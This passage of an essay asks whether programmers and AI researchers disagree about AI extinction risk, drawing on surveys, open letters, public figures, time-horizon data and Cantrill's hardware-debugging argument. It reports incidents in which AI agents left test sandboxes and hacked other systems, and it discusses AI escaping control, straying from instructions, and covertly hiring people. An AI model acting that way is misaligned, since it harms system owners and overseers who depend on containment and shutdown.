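The gap between them is about one standard error, which you might see between two random halves of the same profession. The gap between academics and safety researchers is 1.70, more than four standard errors, and chance is a very poor explanation for a gap that large.

The true groups were probably even smaller. To two decimal places, all nine of the safety researchers' averages are multiples of 1/7 (1.57 is 11/7, and 4.71 is 33/7), which fits a group of seven people. The industry averages are all multiples of 1/14, and the academic ones fit 55 people. Field mentions that only 87 respondents reached the final third of the survey, which would explain the missing people. With groups of 7, 14 and 55, the gap between industry and academics shrinks to about 0.8 standard errors, and the gap between academics and safety researchers to about 3.6. The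 pattern still holds, but the safety researchers' averages probably represent only about seven people.

On the nine statements, respondents in industry and academia differed by at most about 1.3 standard errors, and one gap of that size among nine comparisons is unremarkable. The differences also had no consistent direction. People in industry were slightly more likely to call AI a tool without goals, but they had slightly less faith in the off switch and were less likely to say that safety work wastes time.

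These results don't prove that the two groups agree, because so few of the respondents work in industry. The data are compatible with a true gap on the first statement anywhere from about 0.4 points in one direction to a full point in the other, and a full point on a five-point scale would be a real disagreement. The much larger UCL survey provides better evidence. It compared researchers in universities and industry, and about 3% in each group named existential risk, according to RAI UK.

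The difference with safety researchers is real, but it partly reflects who was surveyed. Most of the safety researchers in Field's study came through the Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship, a programme for people working on AI safety that also funded the study. Somebody who thinks catastrophic risks are overstated is unlikely to apply. People who work on preventing catastrophe tend to take it seriously, and would do so whether or not they were right.

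In the first and last rows of the table, 43% said the risks were overstated and 77% said researchers should be concerned about them. Those shares add up to 120%, so if the same people answered both questions, at least 20% agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, since someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 3% and keeps hearing 50% should agree that the risk is overstated and that it deserves somebody's attention. People arguing publicly about AI tend to place those who hold both views in one camp or the other.

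### "Tool" and "agent" inside machine learning

Field argues that AI experts hold one of two worldviews. Some see AI as a controllable tool, like other software. They think its catastrophic risks are exaggerated and that people can switch it off if it misbehaves. Others see future AI as an uncontrollable agent, more like a new species, that will develop a drive to preserve itself.

The first worldview is more or less what a veteran programmer means by "it's just software". Everyone in Field's sample had either taken graduate-level courses in machine learning or worked in it for at least a year, and 37% of them still agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own. Ignorance of how models learn from data therefore can't fully explain this view.

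"Two worldviews" overstates the result, though. Field linked pairs of statements when the correlation between their answers was at least 0.25 and unlikely to be chance; he did not sort people into two groups. For example, people who thought AGI was too far away to worry about also tended to think the risks overstated, but the correlation was 0.33, which means one answer accounts for only about 11% of the variation in the other. Plenty of respondents must have combined "tool" answers with "agent" ones. Half of the sample (51%) agreed that advanced AI will develop drives towards self-preservation and control, probably including many who had never seen themselves as part of a camp.

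Field also writes that people with the "agent" view were less likely to work in engineering roles. The safety researchers may account for much of this apparent link to programmers, since they held that view most strongly and had described their work as safety rather than engineering. The survey can't isolate engineers in any case, because it offered a single option for an "industry engineer or researcher". Someone who maintains a company's training software and someone who invents new algorithms would both have ticked it.

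The study also included few veterans. Academics, the most experienced group, had a median of about five years in machine-learning roles. Field compared machine-learning people who work in different places. This argument is usually about people like a programmer with twenty years in banking software and no training in machine learning, and such people were not eligible to take part.

### What would settle it

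We can't tell from existing surveys whether the disagreement between programmers and machine-learning researchers is large, small or the reverse of what people expect. To find out, someone would need to ask both groups the same questions and record how long each person has worked, which would not be especially difficult.

The survey should start with an open question about what worries people most, before any mention of extinction can influence their answers. It should then ask for separate probabilities of a catastrophe from accident, misuse and loss of control by a stated date, and define each term. Even a technical audience needs these definitions. When 49% of the developers in Greif's survey said that they run AI models on their own machines, Bos and Tolinski didn't believe it and concluded that many had misunderstood the question. If programmers can misunderstand "local AI", they will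 need at least a sentence explaining "loss of control". A random half of the respondents should give their probabilities in the form "1 in X", to measure the effect that Karger and colleagues found.

Choosing whom to ask is harder, because programmers have no equivalent of researchers' publication lists, and a link on a programming website attracts mainly its regular visitors. One solution is to recruit both groups from the same employers. A large bank or hospital network has people who maintain its systems and people who train its models, and they read much the same news and hear the same company announcements. The organisers could invite a random selection of each group without mentioning risk, then follow up with a sample of those who don't reply. They should include AI companies but report those results separately, since AI company employees differ from everyone else in too many other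 ways.

Besides job titles, a survey should ask how much of the past year respondents spent writing ordinary code, training models and supervising AI agents, whether they have studied machine learning, and how much they have read about AI safety. Field found that people who knew more terms from the safety literature were somewhat more worried, so a difference between the professions might be explained by how much their members have read about the subject.

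Suppose half of researchers and 40% of programmers give catastrophe at least a 5% chance. A survey would need about 385 answers from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance. Splitting each profession into veterans and newer people makes four groups, which raises the total to about 1,540 answers. That would take roughly 10,000 invitations at the 15% response rate of AI Impacts' 2023 survey, or about 36,000 at UCL's 4.3%. Both organisations have managed mailings on that scale. Stack Overflow already gets twenty times as many answers and asked its users 103 questions this year, so it could add one about catastrophe and get a rough first look for almost nothing.

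The most informative comparison would be between programmers and researchers with similar experience and habits. If programmers who have trained models answer like researchers, while other programmers don't, knowledge of machine learning probably explains the difference. If veterans in both professions are calmer than their juniors, age or long experience is a more likely explanation than the kind of system they build. A gap between veteran programmers and veteran researchers who use the same agents every day would be the best evidence that the professions really see the danger differently. Even that gap might arise because people who already worry about AI choose to study it. The only way to check would be to survey newcomers to both professions, then survey them again ten years later.

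## Does profession predict sides in the public debate?

Profession is a poor predictor of sides among the famous members of both fields. Some of the researchers who invented modern AI warn of extinction, while others dismiss that warning. Programmers have split in the same way, and people from a mix of professions signed the open letters on each side.

### Two open letters in 2023

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that does research and advocacy on large-scale risks from AI, published a one-sentence statement with a list of signatories. The signatories agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement gives no probability, so people who put the risk at 1% and people who put it at 50% could both honestly sign it.

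According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the statement's signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Meta's leaders had not signed. The list is good evidence that many eminent researchers took the risk of extinction from AI seriously.

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* is poor evidence about programmers because it labels signatories only as "AI Scientists" or "Other Notable Figures". The second label covers Bill Gates, who used to write software for a living, but also a congressman and a climate campaigner. Joseph Sifakis also signed, although he has as much professional reason as anyone to see AI as buggy software. He won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for methods of automatically checking that hardware and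 software do what their designers intended.

BCS, the British professional body for computing, began collecting signatures for a reply about a week later, and had more than 1,370 when it published the letter in July. The signatories said that AI is "not an existential threat to humanity" and would be a force for good if people made the right decisions about developing and using it. The first claim contradicts the earlier statement, but the second depends on a big condition. The signatories also wanted international collaboration and "fully resourced regulation", which many people who fear extinction want too.

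The signatories of this letter also came from a mix of professions. BCS's *The future of AI*, which lists those who agreed to be named, includes a software quality specialist, a software architect, philosophers, a journalist, a professor of interactive art, and AI academics such as Alan Bundy, professor of automated reasoning at Edinburgh. BCS has around 70,000 members, so even if all 1,374 people who had signed by mid-July were members, they would make up only about 2%. BCS also had an interest in the outcome, since its chief executive wanted "licensed and ethical professionals" to build AI and BCS awards professional qualifications.

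### Researchers against researchers

Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning, yet they disagree about AI danger. This suggests that knowing how these systems work isn't enough to settle the question.

Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely. O'Brien (2023) reported in *A wave of A.I. luminaries are sending out grim warnings* that Hinton had changed his mind about how well the systems could reason. He feared that machines smarter than people would use everything people had written to learn how to manipulate them, and said he wasn't sure there was a solution. He has put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10% to 20%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*.

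Bengio told O'Brien that he largely shared Hinton's concerns. But he described his "main concern" as people using chatbots for cyberattacks and disinformation, which is misuse rather than loss of control. He had already joined Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak in calling for a six-month pause on developing systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model.

Yann LeCun, one of the inventors of deep learning, told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. He also dismissed the summer's incidents in which AI agents left their test environments and hacked other systems. He made the argument people expect from a veteran programmer, that the agents did what people had asked of them and the sandboxes meant to contain them were "leaky and horribly designed".

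A week after the extinction statement, Andrew Ng, who helped start the research group Google Brain, wrote in *Existential Risk?* (2023) that he didn't understand how AI could lead to human extinction and would talk to people who thought it could. By December he had told a US Senate forum that the odds of extinction were roughly one in 10 million over a century, according to Constantin (2026), in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*. He added that large companies were hyping the fear to get rules that would keep out new competitors. In September 2026 he called the warnings "much more science fiction than science".

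The complaint about motives may be fair for some companies, but it doesn't fit Hinton, who gave up his job before speaking out about the danger. It also doesn't show that the danger isn't real, since a company could exaggerate a real risk for profit.

### Programmers against programmers

Bill Joy co-founded Sun Microsystems and wrote much of the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system. In April 2000 he published *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* in Wired magazine. He feared robots, engineered organisms and tiny machines that could copy themselves, because one mistake or one malicious person might then do unlimited damage, and he wanted scientists to give up some lines of research. After struggling throughout his career to make software reliable, he concluded that people overestimate their ability to design things and that a future full of such machines would probably go worse than its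 enthusiasts imagined.

Joy wrote long before today's trained models, but some current programmers are worried too. Several people with the job title "software engineer" signed *Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 statement by AI company employees. Jon Wolverton, a senior software engineer at Google, commented on the statement that competition pushes the laboratories to minimise their work on catastrophic risks, and that AI "doesn't have an off switch you can just flip". Jeff Klingner, also a senior software engineer at Google, hoped the signatures would show everyone how many others also wanted to slow down.

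On the other side, Bryan Cantrill, chief technology officer of the computer maker Oxide, and Maciej Cegłowski, who runs the bookmarking site Pinboard, have each given well-known talks against the idea that superintelligence threatens humanity. The following table compares people from both professions. "Unworried" refers only to extinction and loss of control, because everyone in the right-hand column accepts that AI can do harm.

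| | Worried | Unworried |
|---|---|---|
| **ML researcher** | **Geoffrey Hinton:** machines cleverer than people could manipulate them. **Yoshua Bengio:** the short-term and long-term dangers are too serious to leave to a few researchers. | **Yann LeCun:** agents escape because of poor system design, which people can fix. **Andrew Ng:** nobody has explained a plausible route to extinction. |
| **Programmer** | **Bill Joy:** people design badly, and machines that copy themselves would multiply the mistakes. **Jon Wolverton:** AI has no simple off switch, and competition discourages caution. | **Bryan Cantrill:** intelligence alone isn't enough to build things in the physical world. **Maciej Cegłowski:** the fear depends on a chain of doubtful assumptions. |

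Joy and LeCun are in opposite corners of the table, although both start from much the same observation, that people build computer systems badly. LeCun concludes that people should build them better, while Joy doubted that they could do so reliably enough when one failure might be irreversible.

### The letter from inside the companies

The July letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, is the largest public statement so far by people who build advanced AI. A copy from 28 July has 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. Of the signatories, 533 were employees of Anthropic, 330 of OpenAI, 191 of Google and 62 of Meta. In *Open letters about AI development*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reported that the total had reached 1,324 by 2 August. He thought that people were taking the risk more seriously because AI was already doing so much of the companies' own work.

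The signatories' job titles make it impossible to count how many are engineers and how many are researchers. Mike Krieger, the engineer who co-founded Instagram, and Nicholas Joseph, who leads the first stage of training for Anthropic's models, are both listed as "Member of Technical Staff, Anthropic". Hundreds of others have the same title or none.

The signatories also disagree with each other, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out. The Google researcher Danny Sawyer thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he thinks a planned attempt would be better than a panicked one. Among the comments on *Pacing the Frontier*, Leo Gao of OpenAI describes a "deadly race" that humanity must slow down to survive. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic doesn't believe the current pace is dangerous yet. Counting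 all 1,324 signatories as "worried" would hide most of these differences.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, one of the signatories, had spent about three years in AI research, mostly at OpenAI. On 8 September he resigned from Anthropic and, in a post, accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". He said AI developers sincerely think their work might wipe out humanity before the decade ends. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the post passed 150 million views and that Coxon pointed out he had left two months before his company shares would have vested.

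Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems behave as people want), publicly agreed with him and put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years at more than 10%. That is over a million times Ng's figure, for a period one-tenth as long. Karger and colleagues produced a gap of about that size by changing a question from percentages, which Hubinger used, to "1 in X", which Ng used. But Ng also calls the whole idea science fiction, so he plainly means a tiny number. He and Hubinger both have long careers in machine learning, and they really do disagree this much.

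In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that Coxon is well placed to report what his former colleagues commonly think, but has no special authority on whether humanity will survive the next five years. Marcus is confident that it will.

Cal Newport, a computer science professor at Georgetown University, was harsher. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, he argues that nobody knows how to build a machine too capable to control, and that the companies are "many, many key technical innovations away". He calls it an old Silicon Valley trope that AI will make those innovations itself. He accuses supporters of this idea of avoiding technical details, but he doesn't name any of the missing innovations in his reply. Joseph at least gives specifics in a comment on *Pacing the Frontier*, saying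 that the models write infrastructure, optimise code and help to design and analyse experiments, and that they do more of this every month. That makes the idea more than a trope now, though it isn't evidence that the process will run out of control.

Newport thinks the companies' belief in superintelligence leads them to run reckless experiments. He expects more "cyber mayhem" and wants outside intervention. He and Coxon disagree about extinction, but both think the companies are behaving irresponsibly.

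Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, has worked in the field for almost fifty years. In an interview with Lehmann (2026), *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, he called it "complete and absolute nonsense" that AI systems will come alive, resent their exploitation and wipe out humanity. Few of the worried researchers predict that. Paul Christiano, who formerly led alignment research at OpenAI, warned that if people built a superintelligence without much better alignment, they would permanently lose control of it. This could happen even if the system were neither alive nor resentful. Kaplan's stronger point is that public debate should concentrate on clear, near-term risks such as cybersecurity.

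Neither sceptic has an obvious place in the table. Newport mainly researched the theory of distributed computing. Kaplan earned a doctorate in AI in 1979, then co-founded a company that sold expert systems, which are programs that rely on rules written by people, as SpamAssassin does. Kaplan is an "AI veteran", but much of his AI experience is with hand-written software.

### Why famous names are a poor sample

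Examples of worried and unworried people in both professions disprove the claims that every researcher is worried and that no programmer is, but they don't show how common each view is. If half of all researchers feared extinction and only one programmer in a thousand did, a country with a million programmers would still have a thousand worried ones, more than enough to provide examples.

People with strong opinions are also more likely to become famous. Hall interviewed Artem Dinaburg, chief research scientist at the security company Trail of Bits, for *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*. Dinaburg regards the incidents so far as mostly security incidents, admits that alignment looks much harder than his own work, and won't predict the future. Many people in both professions may hold similar views, but such views attract less press and don't fit either side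 of the debate. Ng cited the Stanford researcher Chris Manning for the claim that a "large, quiet majority" in AI doesn't share the safety campaigners' views. But half of the researchers who answered the AI Impacts survey later that year gave catastrophe at least a 5% chance, so researchers who stay quiet aren't necessarily unworried.

Programmers argue both sides of the AI danger debate on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with them. But most users write under pseudonyms, so a reader usually can't tell a thirty-year veteran from a student.

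Employers may matter more than professions. Meta's leaders did not sign the 2023 extinction statement, and LeCun worked at Meta. Google has far more engineers than Anthropic but supplied just over a third as many signatures to the July 2026 letter. Perhaps Anthropic attracts worried people, or the letter circulated more widely there. Signing was also fairly safe for some employees, because Anthropic's chief executive had signed and OpenAI endorsed the letter's aim in a statement quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

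The Anthropic researcher Samuel Marks said that, in general, the more senior an AI developer is, the more concerned they are about AI. If true, this contradicts the idea that experience makes people calmer. But at a young company the senior people are often those who joined early, and many of Anthropic's early employees joined because they were already worried about AI.

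## What does "it's just buggy software" argue?

Programmers use "it's just buggy software" to make at least four arguments about AI. Three are reasons not to fear losing control of it, and the fourth is a reason to worry now.

| Argument | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| **Weakness** | Taking control from people would mean getting many difficult steps right. AI systems often fail at much easier things. | AI can't take over. |
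| **Repair** | People notice bugs and fix them. If a fix fails, they can switch the machine off. | Problems won't last long enough to become catastrophes. |
| **Ordinary harm** | Buggy software already hurts people. Companies are giving buggy AI important jobs. | The danger is careless deployment, and it has already arrived. |
| **Difficulty** | To wipe out humanity, an AI would have to build new weapons. Building new things takes human qualities besides intelligence, and programs lack them. | Even a superintelligent AI couldn't do it. |

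### A reason to relax and a reason to worry

People who say "it's just buggy software" can be making two different arguments. Suppose an AI agent deletes a company's customer records while tidying up some files. One programmer might use the phrase to mean that bugs limit the damage AI can do, since an agent that can't tidy a folder won't be able to conquer the world. Another might mean that bugs cause the damage, and want to know who gave the agent permission to delete anything.

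These two views are compatible, because one is about loss of control and the other about accidents. Bryan Cantrill of Oxide holds both. In slides for a 2023 talk, Cantrill called the risk of extinction "de minimis", meaning too small to bother with, and then warned that existing institutions will abuse AI, deliberately or by accident. Programmers who argue this way can cite many past software accidents, some of them fatal. They want testing, tight permissions and regulators who enforce the rules. Anyone reassured by the phrase may have misunderstood the speaker.

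The ordinary harm argument also weakens the repair argument. Repair depends on companies noticing faults and taking the time to fix them. If companies are careless enough to put unreliable AI in charge of drug doses, it's hard to see why they would become careful when they have a more powerful system to contain.

### How an unreliable system gets things done

The weakness argument is strongest when the job has many steps. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time, it will complete a twenty-step plan only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰), and a hundred-step plan less than 1% of the time. An agent can therefore do very well in a short demonstration and still fail often at longer jobs.

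But that calculation assumes nobody notices a mistake until the end. If the agent can reliably check each step and retry it once if it fails, each step fails only one time in 400, and the twenty-step plan works 95% of the time.

The same thing happens with whole tasks. An agent that succeeds half the time will fail five independent attempts in a row with probability 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If a dependable check can pick out a successful attempt, the chance of getting one within five tries is about 97%. The retries and the check improve reliability without changing the model, whose capability (what it can do at its best) was already enough for the task.

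Real attempts aren't independent, though. METR examined GPT-5's results on tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours, which is around the model's 50% time horizon. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks and always failed on another third, so retrying helps only with the remaining third. If it has an even chance on each of those, five attempts raise its overall success rate from 50% to 66%, and no number of attempts can raise it above 67%.

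Harder tasks leave more room for improvement through repeated attempts. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a March 2026 post by Ajeya Cotra of METR, describes 19 software tasks that METR expected to take people more than eight hours. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four that it solved reliably. A programmer who needed it to work every time would have called it useless for most of these tasks, but someone willing to keep retrying, with a good way to check the results, could have got nearly three-quarters of them done.

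The check matters as much as the retries. Suppose each attempt has a 50% chance of being right, and the check accepts one wrong answer in ten. Five attempts then give a right answer 89% of the time and a wrong answer that passes the check 9% of the time. More attempts barely help, because the share of accepted answers that are right stays at 91%. Programmers can often check code by running it, but a doctor may have no quick way to check a diagnosis.

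In many attacks on computers, success is easy to check because the attacker either gets in or doesn't, and a failed attempt often does the attacker little harm. An AI system trying to escape human control would have less room for failure if people shut it down after its first clumsy attempt. The weakness argument is therefore a better explanation of why a takeover might fail than of why cybercrime would.

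"Buggy" also covers two faults, and an agent can have one without the other. It may be bad at finishing its work, or bad at staying within its instructions while it works. Failing to finish work makes a takeover less likely, but straying from instructions doesn't, and it becomes more worrying as the agent gets better at everything else.

### Twenty-seven hours

A programmer who formed an opinion of AI agents in early 2025 was judging systems that succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a person an hour. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. Another year at that rate would multiply it by ten, to almost seven weeks of human work. That rate may not continue, but a claim like "it can't even do easy things"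 needs a date because the systems have been changing so quickly.

The November figure of 27 hours is not very exact. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks really take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's human times were consistently too long or too short, so the November figure could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. An error that large in either direction equals a little over four months of progress at the current pace.

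METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) had already warned in March that noise in the human times probably made the best models' 50% horizons look too long. One rough correction cut them by about 30%, though METR couldn't rule out a cut of anywhere from zero to 60%. The same noise probably makes the 80% horizons look too short.

A tenfold increase in time horizon also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. That makes some of the early progress less impressive, but not the progress since March 2025, because the best models had already passed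 30 minutes by then.

None of this makes the agents dependable, since they still fail half the time on tasks at their 50% horizon. METR also gives 80% horizons, but it doesn't report 99% ones, because measuring them would take many more tasks, and very short ones. The difference between 80% and 99% reliability would matter a lot to a bank processing payments.

Agents also do much worse in ordinary work than on tests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates extrapolated from METR's measurements with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task length was 33 times what OpenAI's data supported and 41 times what Google's supported. Naam discusses the objection that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible, but a gap that large still supports the weakness argument. Programmers who say that agents do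 worse on their messy systems than on tests are probably right.

METR compares a time horizon to the work of a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project. Unlike METR's tasks, most jobs involve other people and have no automatic test for success. According to Newsroom America, models in the November update also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards success, has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics, but it is harder to use when nobody can quickly judge success.

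METR's tasks also don't measure whether an agent can get a new circuit board to work, which is where the difficulty argument begins.

### A processor that kept resetting

Cantrill gave the difficulty argument in full in *Intelligence is not Enough*, a talk at a conference for software developers in October 2023. He was responding to posts he had read on Twitter, one of which supported a pause in AI research, put the chance of annihilation at 5% and complained that nobody had offered a substantial counter-argument.

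He first asked how a computer program would kill everybody. The concrete answers he knew of were getting nuclear weapons, making a new bioweapon or inventing molecular nanotechnology (machines built from individual molecules). He set nuclear weapons aside because serious people have worried about them from the beginning. The other two require an AI to design something new and make it work in the physical world. He was willing to ignore the AI's motives and how it would manufacture anything, and asked whether intelligence alone is enough for engineering.

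Oxide had just built a new computer, including its own network switch and almost all of the low-level software. Cantrill thought this must be easier than making a new bioweapon, and the project had still nearly gone wrong many times.

The main processor, an AMD chip, once wouldn't start. The engineers followed the documented power-on sequence, but each time the processor went back to the beginning after 1.25 seconds of inactivity. They suspected the power supply, but their measurements looked good. Improving it until it was extraordinarily good changed nothing, and AMD's own tool for checking the power found no fault. They then tried experiments that shouldn't have made any difference, such as attaching tiny wires to pins their design didn't use.

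Finding the cause took several weeks. During startup, the processor signals another chip, the voltage regulator, to adjust the voltage. The regulator should make the change and send a message to confirm it. Oxide's regulator set exactly the right voltage, but because of a bug in its firmware (the software built into a device), it never sent the message. Without this confirmation, the processor restarted after 1.25 seconds. AMD's tool had missed the fault because it didn't check for the message. With corrected firmware, the processor started.

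Cantrill described several more of these. A network card would not start until the engineers replaced a resistor with one with about half the resistance. The card's connections then failed intermittently until the team discovered that it needed a second reset, which the startup software on older computers had been performing for years. Another part stopped working altogether because somebody had loaded the wrong reel of components into an assembly machine, and the manufacturer had to rework about 1,200 cards in 96 hours.

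Any of these faults could have left Oxide with no product. They tended to appear where components met, and Cantrill said that the documentation was wrong and the solution was often something that "shouldn't" have worked. He inferred that a superintelligence would never have suggested such a solution. He said that resilience, teamwork, rigour, optimism and curiosity got the team through. He argued that computer programs have no willpower or drive, let alone those deeper qualities, so AI can be useful to engineers but "cannot engineer autonomously".

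The argument still appeals to developers. In *Notes from Bryan Cantrill's "Intelligence is not Enough"*, Nielsen calls it a "cogent case" for human values and repeats the point that an artificial superintelligence would have missed the solutions.

### Could an AI have found the missing message?

Liron Shapira devoted an hour-long podcast episode, *Superintelligent AI vs. Real-World Engineering* (2025), to the talk and "completely" disagreed with it. His disagreement is unsurprising, since he volunteers for PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI. But one can doubt Cantrill's inference without sharing Shapira's fears.

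Cantrill is right that nobody could have found the fault just by thinking, and that someone had to do experiments on the board. But more intelligence might still have helped, since a large part of intelligence is choosing the right experiment. A processor that stops after exactly 1.25 seconds seems to be waiting for something. An engineer who wondered what that was might have looked at the messages between the two chips in the first week, though this is very easy to say in hindsight. When Cantrill says that a superintelligence wouldn't have suggested the solution, he assumes it would believe the documentation. Good engineers stop believing the documentation after a while, and a better engineer might stop sooner.

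Resilience may not require willpower either. Ordinary code can keep sending an agent back to work until a test passes, however many attempts have failed. METR's example of a task that takes several hours is "iteratively debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems". That describes Oxide's struggles fairly well, apart from hardware work such as soldering. Models can now do software tasks more than a day long about half the time, so Cantrill's claim that AI cannot engineer autonomously no longer holds for software of that kind.

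On larger projects, people still supply much of the judgement that Cantrill considers essential. OpenAI announced in September that it had an "automated research intern", which works under human direction and can carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and that system is also meant to work under supervision.

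METR's results don't test Cantrill's claim about hardware. A good test would be to give an agent a faulty board like Oxide's, the usual measuring instruments and a technician who follows its instructions. If the agent found the missing message, the human qualities Cantrill lists would look much less essential. If it spent weeks adjusting the power supply, he would have a stronger argument than he had in 2023.

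The technician's example also weakens the objection that AI has no arms or legs. An AI system could pay people to do physical work, perhaps without telling them what it was for. In cases of misuse, people are involved from the start. A determined group trying to make a weapon would have its own resilience and teamwork and might need AI only for expertise, so Cantrill's argument does little to rule out that danger.

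Some catastrophes also don't require a new weapon. An attack on a power grid's computers could use flaws that already exist. People could lose control without anyone being killed, by handing over one decision after another until they could no longer take them back. Cantrill could fairly reply that either of these would need many more steps to cause human extinction. In his talk, he gives good reasons to think extinction by an invented superweapon is less likely, but he says much less about the other dangers.

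### Cats, emus and webcams

Maciej Cegłowski of Pinboard made a broader case in 2016, six years before ChatGPT. His talk, *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*, responded to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom had argued that a machine a little smarter than people could improve its own design, quickly become vastly smarter and then pursue its goals at humanity's expense. Cegłowski admitted that the premises sounded reasonable but gave many reasons to reject the conclusion.

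Some of Cegłowski's arguments anticipate Cantrill's. He noted that Stephen Hawking, though much cleverer than a cat, would have had trouble getting an unwilling one into a carrier, and that the Australian army used machine guns against a population of emus in the 1930s and failed to defeat them. He also described a brilliant roommate who mostly lay around, and argued that a genius stranded alone on an island couldn't build much because people depend on each other's knowledge and tools.

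The examples show that intelligence doesn't automatically give anyone power, but they don't show that it gives very little. Australia later had far more success against emus by paying bounties for dead ones.

Cegłowski's objection based on the AI of his time has held up only in part. He said that progress was coming from pouring huge amounts of data into fairly simple neural networks, which was true then and for years afterward. He added that such a network has no obvious place where it could adjust itself to become smarter. But AI systems can speed up AI research without editing their own weights, by writing code and running experiments as people do. Newsroom America mentions a heavily redacted METR study from November which found that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic. A doubling is far short of Bostrom's sudden explosion, but the process Cegłowski doubted has begun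 in a modest form.

He also argued that people can reasonably reject a strange belief because of who holds it and how they behave, even when they can't immediately refute it. If robed strangers come to the door with a clever proof that a UFO is on its way, it is sensible to close the door. To him, the fear of superintelligence looked like a religion for people who love computers. That resemblance was a reasonable warning sign in 2016. It is a much weaker one now that Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and more than a thousand employees of AI companies have signed warnings, although eminent people can still be wrong as a group.

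Cegłowski's argument about bugs supports a quite different conclusion from his argument about cats. He said that people can't build a secure webcam, and that somebody had recently exploited a flaw in code on the Ethereum network to take tens of millions of dollars. He saw no reason to expect programmers to write a perfect moral code, on the first try, for a machine that keeps rewriting itself. He meant this as a criticism of people who hoped to make superintelligence safe by careful design. But if such a machine were possible, his argument would be an excellent reason not to build it. Bill Joy, who was frightened by the prospect, had said much the same in 2000.

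### The second chance

If someone complains that nobody gets things right the first time, most programmers can reply that they don't have to, because they can release a program, find its faults and fix them. Oxide's computer had many faults, but customers eventually received a working machine.

The repair argument probably has the most experience behind it, and it includes the option of switching the system off. To do that in time, somebody has to notice the problem, reach every copy of the system and accept losing what it provides. That is usually easy for a chatbot on one company's servers, but much harder once a developer has released a model's weights for anyone to download, or once a hospital can't function without the system.

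Repair also requires people to survive the first serious failure with enough control to fix it. Oxide could have gone bankrupt over a missing message, but its employees would have survived. Someone who trusts in repair can answer that small failures will come before large ones and give people time to learn. The hacking incidents of summer 2026 may be such a warning. But a warning helps only if developers can find and remove the cause of the small failure, as Oxide's engineers did with the regulator's firmware. It is far from obvious that anyone can do this with a trained model.

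## Can a trained model be debugged and patched like a program?

Programmers repair a fault by reproducing it, finding its cause, changing the cause, and testing that the fault doesn't return. Developers of trained models now follow the same steps and have fixed some serious faults that way. But every step works less well on a model, mainly because nobody can read the weights to see why a fault occurs or what else a change will affect.

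In a 2025 essay, Boyd Kane listed beliefs that are true of ordinary software but false of AI. These beliefs are that bugs come from mistakes in the code and careful reading will find them, that a fixed bug won't come back, that the same input always gives the same result, and that developers can build software that meets a given specification. Kane thinks the software industry spent forty years teaching the public about bugs, and that people now misapply the lesson to chatbots.

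In *AI is not software* (2024), David Manheim argued that people shouldn't think of a model as software at all, because an algorithm "grows" it. He compared models to wedding photos, which people store and edit with software but which aren't software. The comparison is weak because a photo doesn't do anything when someone opens it, and a model does. Manheim soon conceded in *Technologies and Terminology* that he had misstated the case, and adopted a reader's suggestion that an AI system is software in roughly the way a human being is chemistry. The same reader, commenting on *AI is not software*, added that fixes to the code sometimes "kinda work" on AI, as drugs do on people. This version of the argument is better because it leaves open which repairs work and how well.

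Kane posted his list, *Beliefs that are true for regular software*, to Hacker News under the username beyarkay. One programmer who replied described a typical old bug in which the program crashes whenever somebody types an apostrophe in the name field, so the receptionist keeps a note taped to the monitor. Suppose a hotel uses this program and a guest called O'Brien arrives.

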